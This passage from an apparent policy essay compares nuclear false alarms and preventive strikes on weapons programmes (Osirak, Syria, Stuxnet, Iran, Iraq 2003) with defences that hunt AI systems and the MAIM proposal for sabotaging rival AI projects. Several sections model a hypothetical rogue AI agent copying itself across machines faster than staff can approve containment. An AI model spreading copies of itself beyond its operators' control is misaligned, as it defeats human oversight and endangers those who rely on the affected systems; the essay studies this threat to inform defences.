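Investigators blamed the false alarm on a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared NORAD's messages. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Yet NORAD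 could not see what it was sending them, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, which led bomber crews to start their engines again.

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several American missile launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, checked the satellite images, saw no launch, and reported a false alarm. He also reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more missiles and that the system was too new to trust. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, a satellite had wrongly registered sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds as missile launches.

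Podvig agrees that Petrov judged the alarm correctly but thinks the popular account, in which he prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger. The alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, which had received earlier false alarms with some regularity. Podvig finds no evidence that senior officers were ready to believe the alarm or were considering any action. If they had believed it, they would at most have issued the preliminary command. Chatham House likewise says that Petrov's report may have prevented that command. The evidence consists mostly of memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, so it cannot settle what the General Staff would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

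The fourth alarm came on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the site, and a Russian early-warning radar detected it. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorising a launch, to consult military leaders. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source who knew the system confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. No account of the incident suggests that anyone issued a preliminary command.

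In all four cases, people had reasons from outside the warning system to doubt the alarm. They expected any nuclear war to follow a long crisis, and Soviet operators knew that their equipment was unreliable. A better detector would raise fewer false alarms, but its operators might be less inclined to question the ones that remained.

### Turning the record into probabilities

Engineers estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened by breaking them into steps and estimating how likely each step is. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, considers the method promising for nuclear war but hard to transfer from fields such as nuclear power. The first steps are easy to count. American officers held 78 conferences to evaluate possible missile threats in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Only four alarms in those 18 months led to the next level, a threat assessment conference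 with more senior officers. As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened the final level, a missile attack conference that includes the president.

Barrett and colleagues combined such counts with estimates of how often crises occur. Their model draws on false alarm data from 1977 to 1983, when the number of first-level conferences ranged from 43 to 255 a year. It treats one American-Russian crisis every 50 years as most likely, with each crisis lasting 13 to 30 days. During a crisis, an alarm from a single kind of sensor can reach the leadership if nobody resolves it in time. The model assumes that the time needed to resolve an alarm varies randomly around an average. If the average is *y* minutes and the decision time is *w* minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is

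e^(−*w*/*y*)

Suppose an alarm takes one minute to resolve on average. At the highest rate, a 30-day crisis would bring about 21 alarms. The chance that at least one is still unresolved when the decision time runs out is about 2% if that time is seven minutes and about 66% if it is three. Nobody knows the decision time precisely, and this difference of four minutes changes the chance more than thirtyfold.

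The model gives these yearly probabilities that either country would launch in response to a false alarm:

| Assumption | Average | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might launch only in crises | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are so wide mainly because there is almost no data on the last steps. For a step that has never occurred in *n* opportunities, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability as equally likely, then update on the record. This gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2). If none of four threat assessment conferences led to a missile attack conference, the estimated chance that the next one will is 1 in 6. With no opportunities on record, the estimate is 1 in 2, which reflects only the starting assumption.

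Critics of such models also dispute what counts as a false alarm. Marsh objected that Sennott and Crissey, in earlier work, had counted every conference called to evaluate a possible threat. The number of conferences had risen partly because sensors were more sensitive and the Soviet Union was testing more missiles. She also objected to their assumption that retaliation would be automatic if an alarm went unresolved for too long. Barrett and colleagues' model allows for leaders waiting, but they assume Soviet and Russian procedures work much like American ones. If Podvig is right that the Soviet Union would have waited for explosions before retaliating, their model probably overstates the Soviet part of the risk.

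The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, because people would have more time to recognise a false alarm. The number of false alarms would stay the same.

### Safety or luck

The absence of accidental nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk was low. At a yearly risk of 0.02%, the chance of getting through 40 years without one is about 99%. At 2% it is about 45%, and at 7% about 5%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 7%, but it only about doubles the odds of 0.02% relative to 2%.

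Survivorship bias makes the record of false alarms harder to interpret. A full-scale nuclear war might leave few people to study false alarms, so those who do study them will nearly always find that the alarms ended well, whether the world had been safe or very lucky. How each alarm was resolved is better evidence of how safe the world was, especially if researchers can tell how many independent safeguards remained.

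Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked during the 1980 false alarm, because people recognised the error and no launch was close. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought officials had been too quick to blame a cheap chip rather than deeper faults in the design. A Soviet missile test at the same moment, or a tense political crisis, might have led the same officers to launch their bombers or do something worse. Hart and Goldwater also doubted whether the officers could have handled a real attack if false data had come first, a weakness that an adversary could exploit.

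Improving the sensors does not resolve this uncertainty. In Barrett and colleagues' model, fewer false alarms mean fewer chances to see people handle one correctly, so the estimated chance of mishandling the next one rises and offsets part of the benefit. Owners of AI-hunting defences may be able to learn more from their mistakes, since most wrongful deletions would leave people alive to investigate them. But owners may not hear about a mistaken covert strike, because the victim may never know whose system carried it out.

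### Deciding in advance

Leaders who fear that an attack will kill them or cut them off can authorise others to act in their place, which is called pre-delegation. This makes retaliation more certain and so discourages an attack on the leadership, but it also gives more people the power to make a fatal mistake. Under pre-delegation, commanders may have instructions to fire on signs of an attack, an arrangement that needs no computers or radar. Marsh notes that Bracken counted this arrangement as a form of launch on warning.

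The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation. It used rockets to send launch orders directly to missile silos, bypassing the normal chain of command. The preliminary command would authorise a reserve command post to order a launch, but only after the post had detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have had.

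Documents show that the Soviet Perimeter system never operated fully automatically, although it is often called the "Dead Hand", a machine that would retaliate even if everyone in charge were dead. Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s. They considered activating it in a period of danger and telling the adversary, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership, but the idea did not win enough support. Perimeter was also very different from launch on warning because it required nuclear explosions, so a satellite's mistake alone could not set it off. It could let leaders wait during an ambiguous alarm without losing the ability to retaliate.

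Russia may now rely more on warning. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use after reliable data show that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to massive attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may intend the wording to make attackers uncertain, and that the old reasons for waiting still apply.

AI could shorten the time for such decisions or improve the evidence behind them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may shorten response times and make failures harder to address. In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that AI could encourage riskier nuclear postures even if it never made a disarming strike reliable. A rival would see no sign that AI was finding its missile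 launchers in existing satellite data, so suspicion alone might push it towards launch on warning.

AI might also advise the people who judge alarms. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report on workshops where experts thought that a proven AI adviser could reduce human error. Many also feared that an adversary could hack it, corrupt its training data or manipulate its inputs. Petrov doubted the alarm he saw partly because he expected a real American attack to be larger. An AI adviser could learn to apply the same test, but an adversary who knew this could fake an attack of the expected size.

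Replacing many people with one model would also remove a safeguard. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the mistake. Thirty copies of the same AI model, given the same data, would probably all have refused or all have obeyed.

### When software spreads faster than people can approve a response

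The decision-time sum also applies to a rogue AI if the missile's flight time is replaced by the time the AI takes to spread beyond control. Suppose the cloud company from the earlier example has found three copies of an agent, and its defence can remove up to 1,000. Growing from three copies to 1,000 takes about 8.4 doublings. The company's staff need two hours to confirm what the agent is, two hours to reach the executives and lawyers who can approve a response, and one hour to carry it out.

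| Copies double every | Time until 1,000 copies | Time staff need | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 8.4 hours | 5 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 36 minutes | 5 hours | 5 hours | None |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 hours | 5 hours | 3.6 hours too late |

In the last case, either the defence acts without approval or it responds too late. If it acts without approval, it launches on warning, and with the detector described earlier, almost every deletion would be a mistake.

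Slowing the agent's growth would gain the company more time than strengthening the hunter. If the defence could remove 10,000 copies instead of 1,000, the company would gain only 3.3 more doublings, or about 33 minutes at the fastest rate. Slowing the agent from one doubling every ten minutes to one every hour would gain seven hours. The company might do this by limiting how quickly any program can start new machines or move data. Like moving submarines away from a coast, this would give people more time without requiring a better detector.

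A defender can undo many containment steps, unlike a missile launch. A machine can pause a suspicious agent in seconds, and people can spend the next five hours deciding whether to delete it. Strategic Air Command did something similar in 1980. Its duty officer could order crews to start their engines on any sign of attack, but launching a nuclear strike required many further decisions by senior leaders. Crews started their engines because of false alarms twice in four days, then shut them down. Afterwards, the command told duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before acting, under most conditions.

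A pause gains time only where the defender controls the machines, because copies of the AI system elsewhere keep multiplying. Even on the defender's own network, a mistaken pause could do permanent harm if it stopped a program that a hospital needed. Precautions can also alarm others. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to signs of the American alert. A US defence official could not rule it out and hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

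Radar operators can also calculate when a missile will land, whereas a defender has to guess how fast an agent will spread, and a few early observations may be misleading. If the company in the table sees copies double every ten minutes on poorly protected machines, it may conclude that it has no time to get approval, even though the agent would spread more slowly on better-protected ones.

Riding out an attack may work between two owners of AI-hunting defences if they keep offline backups, because each can restore its systems and establish who attacked before responding. It is a much worse strategy against a rogue AI, because an agent that keeps copying itself can use each machine it captures to reach more, whereas a missile attack ends when the last warhead lands.

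## What past preventive strikes on weapons programmes achieved

Governments have started wars because they expected an attack, and have bombed or sabotaged weapons programmes they expected to become dangerous, though none has launched nuclear missiles because of a false alarm. In many of these cases, inspectors and historians later learned enough to compare the attackers' beliefs with the facts.

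### How rare preemptive war is

Wars almost never begin because one side thinks an attack is imminent. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three that started mainly for this reason: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, and the war between Israel and its neighbours in 1967. Even in these three, the attackers had other motives.

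Reiter's explanation is largely political. A government that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose the allies it needs. On 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused to let the air force strike first because she feared the United States would not help a country that seemed to have started the war.

In the strike-threshold formula, such political damage lowers *b*, the payoff from striking while the other side waits, and so raises the threshold. A deletion that the attacker could deny would avoid much of this damage. The rarity of preemptive war is therefore weak evidence that owners of AI-hunting defences would hold back. Reiter's count also includes only wars that happened, so it does not measure how likely a frightened government is to strike in a given crisis.

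The 1967 war comes closest to a textbook case. In May, Egypt moved its army into the Sinai desert, expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On the morning of 5 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground, and Israel won the war in six days.

Historians still dispute whether Egypt would have attacked Israel in 1967. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet at the time, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that an attack was coming, and that Israel had decided to attack. American analysts had estimated in late May that Israel would control the air over Sinai within a day if it struck first, and within two or three days if Egypt did. On that estimate, Israel would have lost more lives and aircraft by waiting, but probably still won the war. But waiting also strained the economy, because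 most of Israel's soldiers were reservists with civilian jobs, and the country could not keep them mobilised for long.

Egypt had left its aircraft in the open, which made a surprise attack unusually rewarding. After the war it built concrete shelters for them, so a second surprise attack would have achieved less.

### Two reactors

A strike on a weapons programme is usually preventive, because the target has no weapon yet and no attack is imminent. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Iraq said the reactor was for science, while Israel believed it would produce material for bombs. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains that Israel argued it had to strike before the reactor began operating, since bombing it later could cause a meltdown. This deadline gave Israel a reason to act on the evidence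 it already had.

Israel's raid destroyed the Osiraq reactor, but the reactor may have mattered less to an Iraqi bomb than Israel thought. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the attack substantially delayed a bomb, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium. French technicians and international inspectors would also have made secret production difficult.

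The raid may even have created the programme it aimed to prevent. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme where none had existed, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet within ten years Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

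The raid may therefore have delayed an Iraqi bomb by years if Iraq had already decided to use Osirak to make one, but it may not have delayed it at all if Iraq had not yet decided. Foreign intelligence agencies also failed to keep track of the danger, and inspectors discovered the full size of the covert programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

Braut-Hegghammer, writing about a possible attack on Iran, argues that after a first strike, a government's remaining options are more strikes, containment or regime change. In Iraq between 1991 and 2003, air strikes were largely ineffective, containment broke down and regime change was disastrous.

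Israel's second attack on a reactor had a clearer result. On 6 September 2007, its aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria. American officials later said the building had contained a nearly complete reactor, built with North Korean help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. Before the strike, American intelligence agencies were confident that it was a reactor but much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to bomb the site, partly for that reason, and Israel acted alone.

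Syria cleared away the rubble, put up another building and did not retaliate. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid responding. Nobody has found evidence that Syria built another reactor. Syria had relied on foreign designers and a single site, so it was less able than Iraq to start again by another route. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding hard anyway, so it is impossible to say how much of the lasting delay the strike caused.

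### Stuxnet, a weapon that copied itself

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the closest precedent for a hunter AI. It spread from machine to machine, looking for the equipment that controlled the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. There it changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while showing operators normal readings. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged responsibility.

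Iran replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges around the end of 2009, and outside analysts suspect that Stuxnet was the cause. Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from almost no time to about two years. Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing, but it might have grown faster without the attack.

Stuxnet's designers had the detailed knowledge of their target that they needed. The worm infected roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but it damaged only machinery that matched a very specific description. It was also programmed to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. These limits prevented widespread damage, although they did not keep the operation secret. Vermeer's digital vermin would not be restricted to such a specific target and might not have a date after which they stop spreading.

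Iran did not know at first that Stuxnet was attacking it, so it had no reason to retaliate. After Stuxnet was discovered, Iran expanded its own cyber forces. American officials blamed Iran for later attacks on the websites of US banks, and for one in 2012 that wiped data from about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Stuxnet was probably only one of the motives, since Iran was also under heavy sanctions. But if these attacks were partly a response to Stuxnet, much of the harm it caused fell on companies that had no part in it.

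### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The attackers knew far more about Iran's programme than Israel had known about Iraq's in 1981, partly because inspectors had been visiting Iran's sites for years. According to Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026), the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

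The uranium was harder to destroy. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. That would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, to the level of about 90% generally used in weapons. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says this material probably survived.

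Officials disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's programme. An early American defence intelligence estimate put the delay at a few months, while President Donald Trump said the sites were "totally destroyed", as Fortune (2025) reported. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* contrasts the united public message from Washington and Jerusalem with more divided intelligence assessments. By May 2026, Reuters' sources described a narrower range of American estimates. These put the time Iran needed to build a bomb at about three to six months before the strikes and about nine months to a year afterwards, a delay of roughly six months.

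The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, this time focusing on conventional military targets. After two months of war, the American estimate was unchanged. Reuters suggests that a much longer delay may require removing or destroying the enriched uranium.

Trump justified the second war by saying that Iran posed an "imminent threat", but the public intelligence gave little support for preemption. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told senators that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure. In her written testimony, quoted by Hall and Schneid (2026), she said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability. The two statements conflict, and neither describes an imminent attack. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that she also said Iran still intended to rebuild, which could be a motive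 for prevention.

Iran retaliated after both attacks. In June 2025 it fired missiles and drones at Israel. In the 2026 war, according to Gabbard, it attacked American and allied interests in the Middle East. Reuters reported that it had also severely restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, blocking about a fifth of the world's oil supply.

Iran also kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, agreed in September on steps for resuming inspections, and cancelled that agreement in November. The strikes also prevented an inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Seventeen months later they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly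 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The evidence on whether Iran has rebuilt is mixed. According to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026), the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that his agency had seen no repairs at the damaged sites since June 2025. But satellite images had earlier shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium. In July, American intelligence judged that Iran's supreme leader wanted a warhead for a long-range missile, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). Iran was also moving troops to protect a fortified nuclear site from a possible commando raid. These reports don't show whether the strikes created the wish for a warhead or only strengthened it.

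Assessments from later in 2026 point to a delay in Iran’s nuclear programme but differ on how much it matters. Officials and experts cited in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026) say the conflict may have slowed the programme without stopping it. Ephraim Asculai, a nuclear specialist interviewed in *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), thinks the delay was significant but warns that Iran still has what it needs to rebuild.

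A strike that delays a programme may still leave other governments with less time to act if they can no longer see what is happening. Suppose that before the strikes, Iran needed five months to build a bomb and inspectors would have noticed within one month. Other governments would have had four months to respond. If Iran now needs ten months but nobody notices for the first eight, they have two. Iran had already restricted inspections in 2021, so the strikes did not cause all of the loss in monitoring. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns more generally that attacks can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

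### Iraq in 2003, a war on a false positive

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 to disarm it of weapons it did not have. An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 had concluded that Iraq was continuing its chemical and biological weapons programmes, and most agencies believed it was restarting its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons ready for use.

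The mistake had several sources. Analysts thought Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges, when it wanted them for rockets. An informant known as Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories. Saddam Hussein also acted as if he had something to hide, partly because he wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had such weapons. A harmless organisation could look guilty in the same way if it hid its systems from a rival's hunters for equally ordinary reasons.

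Intelligence agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. This made the later false alarm more likely, because analysts had reason to think they were underestimating the programme again. By early March 2003, nuclear inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no sign that the programme had been revived. Officials who expected Iraq to hide everything could treat even this lack of evidence as consistent with their suspicion.

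A simple calculation shows how much such habits matter. Suppose analysts start with even odds that a programme exists, then receive three reports, each of which would triple the odds if it were independent. The odds rise to 27 to 1. Inspectors, who would find a real programme 60% of the time, then find nothing. That should cut the odds by 60%, to about 11 to 1, which leaves the analysts 92% sure. But if all three reports depend on the same assumption, they should count only once. The odds would then rise to 3 to 1 and fall to 1.2 to 1 after the inspections, leaving the analysts about 55% sure. An owner of an AI-hunting defence could make the same error by treating three detectors built on the same model as independent evidence.

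### A strike the United States decided against

In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. The prospect of a nuclear-armed China alarmed President John F. Kennedy. In 1963 his envoy in Moscow tried to find out whether the Soviet Union would cooperate against the programme, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest.

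In 1964, a State Department study argued that Chinese nuclear weapons would change the balance of power less than many officials feared, and that an attack might only delay China's programme. That September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers concluded that it would be better to let China test a bomb than to attack without provocation. China carried out its first test in October.

American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but the bomb tested in 1964 used enriched uranium. A strike limited to plutonium production would therefore have missed the material in it. China did not use its nuclear weapons against anyone, and an American president visited Beijing within eight years. Restraint was risky, and one good outcome cannot show that it was the better choice. But if the United States had attacked in 1964, many people would probably have believed afterwards that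 the attack had prevented a disaster.

The United States declined to fight a preventive war while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, says the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting a war. That aversion might be weaker when the attack deletes software and nobody expects deaths.

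### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts these cases among more than a dozen since 1941 in which nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons were targeted. Some, such as the Allied attacks on a heavy-water plant in Norway in the Second World War, took place during wars that had begun for other reasons.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and tested statistically which conditions made this more likely. Including attacks that leaders considered and rejected gives the analysis more cases and captures restraint such as Johnson's, but it also makes the results depend on which governments left records of their discussions.

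A history of violent conflict between two countries was an important predictor of whether one would attack the other's nuclear programme or consider doing so. Both were also more likely when a state believed that the other country might use nuclear weapons or otherwise become aggressive. Contrary to earlier arguments, Fuhrmann and Kreps did not find that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred attacks. This seems to conflict with Reiter's view that preemptive war is rare because of the political consequences of striking first. Both could be right if those consequences restrain most governments but not those that feel most threatened.

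Fox and colleagues later used the original data and code and obtained the same estimate for violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate nearly three standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The check confirms the calculation in Fuhrmann and Kreps, but it does not test whether the result would hold if cases were classified differently. With so few attacks, reclassifying a handful of cases could change the result.

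If the same pattern applied to AI-hunting defences, an alarm about an old enemy would be more likely to lead to a strike than an identical alarm about a neutral company. Part of that difference would be reasonable, since old enemies are more likely to attack. But a rogue AI or a criminal group could exploit it to start a fight by imitating one of the defender's old enemies.

### Data centres as targets

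On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Fortune (2026) wrote that Amazon had reported structural damage and disrupted power.

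Amazon divides its cloud region in the Emirates into three "availability zones", groups of data centres designed so that if one group fails, customers can keep working on the others. The attack took two of the three offline at once. About 60 services failed, as 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported, and the outage affected computing, storage and databases. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery among the businesses affected.

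Recovery was slow. Amazon expected it to be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). By 3 March, Amazon had fully restored three services, while more than a dozen were still disrupted (Moho Amer, *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that services in the region had not fully recovered by 11 March.

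Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli attacks that had begun the day before. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it handled work for the US military. The military does use Amazon's cloud, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. The strikes are good evidence that a government at war will treat data centres as targets. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from developing dangerous AI, so the strikes provide no evidence about preventing it.

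The damage does show a weakness in relying on backups in the same area, because an attacker can disable two zones that would rarely fail together by accident. The owner of an AI-hunting defence would need copies far enough apart that one attacker could not easily reach them all.

### Software that can be copied

How long a strike delays a growing programme depends on how much survives and how quickly the survivors grow. If a strike destroys a share *s* of a capability that doubles every *T*, and growth then continues at the same pace, the delay is

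*T* × log₂(1/(1 − *s*))

| Share destroyed | If the capability doubles every year | If it doubles every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 1 hour |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 3.3 hours |
| 99% | 6.6 years | 6.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 10 years | 10 hours |

The middle column could describe a state building centrifuges or data centres, and the last column could describe a rogue AI copying itself onto new machines. Even a strike that deleted 99.9% of the copies would delay the AI by only ten hours. That delay could still help if people used it to repair the flaws the AI was spreading through. Otherwise the hunter would have to find every copy or keep hunting indefinitely.

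A state's AI project contains both kinds of asset. Chips, power supplies and buildings are slow to replace, like enrichment plants. The trained model is easier to save than Iran's uranium because the owner can copy its weights, the numbers that training produces. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium before the strikes. No comparable count exists for copies of the weights, so an attacker could not know how many it had missed. The owner could also make more copies as soon as it feared a strike.

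But a surviving model needs computers to run on, so destroying most of a rival's data centres could cause a long delay even if every model survived, unless the rival could rent computing power elsewhere. The rival's project is more like Syria's if it depends on hardware that only foreigners can supply, and more like Iran's if the rival can build its own.

How Iraq and Iran responded to strikes may be a better guide to the AI case than how long the strikes delayed their programmes. After a strike, each had reason to hide its work and keep inspectors away. A company or government that lost a data centre to a rival's hunter AI might likewise move its research to secret sites and stop sharing safety information. If the research was dangerous, outsiders would be less likely to notice an accident in time.

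In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply theories of preventive war to the development of artificial general intelligence. They judge the probability of war to be low across three scenarios. They think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on such AI than to stop a rival from getting it first. Their analysis concerns wars between states, which are expensive and public, so it applies less to small covert deletions of AI systems, which a government might not regard as war.

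### Cases missing from the record

Governments choose which programmes to attack, which distorts any comparison between those they attacked and those they left alone. They may strike only when they think they can destroy the target, which would make strikes look more effective than they would be against better-hidden programmes, or they may strike the most determined opponents, who would rebuild after any attack, which would make strikes look less effective. The Iraqi and Iranian cases don't show which of these is true, because nobody can observe the same programme both with and without an attack.

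Threats that worked are also hard to identify. If a government quietly abandons a weapons programme for fear of a raid, no raid takes place, and its leaders have little reason to explain why they stopped. If they stopped for other reasons, a rival may still credit its own threats. Mistaken restraint is easier to see, because people ask after a war whether earlier action would have prevented it. NDU Press (2016) warns that framing policy choices around that question can lead to avoidable violence.

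The largest gap in this evidence is covert sabotage. Researchers could study Stuxnet only because it spread to computers where outsiders found it, and operations that stayed secret are mostly or entirely missing from the known cases. If someone had disabled a rival's AI system in 2025 and the owner had blamed a software fault, the evidence would include neither the operation's success nor any harm it caused.

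## The dispute over sabotaging rivals' AI projects

Governments have bombed and sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes, and some strategists expect them to treat advanced AI projects the same way. The best-known version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Each major power would threaten to disable any rival project that sought dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If every power expected its project to be sabotaged, none would have much reason to seek dominance this way.

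### What MAIM proposes

Other countries have two reasons to fear a project to build superintelligence. If the developer keeps control of the superintelligence, it could overpower them, perhaps even if they have nuclear weapons. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, including its allies. Promises would do little to reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

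The main worry in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rival. If a recursion speeds up the leader's research tenfold, the leader will make five years of ordinary progress in the six months before the rival can begin its own.

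MAIM orders a rival's possible responses to an AI project by severity. The rival starts with espionage to learn what the project is doing. It can then secretly degrade training runs, much as Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges. Open cyberattacks come next, and strikes on data centres are among the most severe responses. The milder responses are meant to show growing alarm and give the developer a chance to stop before the rival escalates.

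Several measures are supposed to keep this arrangement stable. Governments would discuss in advance which activities they would not tolerate and let others check what their data centres were doing. They would also avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals lost hope of stopping them by limited means. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal therefore depends on data centres staying vulnerable.

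Leaving data centres vulnerable to attack would resemble the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. Each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation, so neither could hope to strike first and then block the response. A rival that saw a heavily protected data centre under construction might find it as alarming as a nationwide missile defence and attack before it was finished.

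One weakness of the comparison is that the treaty left cities exposed but still let both sides protect the weapons they needed for retaliation. MAIM leaves the AI project itself exposed, along with any hospital records or banking services on the same machines. A data centre that a rival government can easily disable may also be easier for a criminal group or a rogue AI to disable.

### Disabling a project before it succeeds

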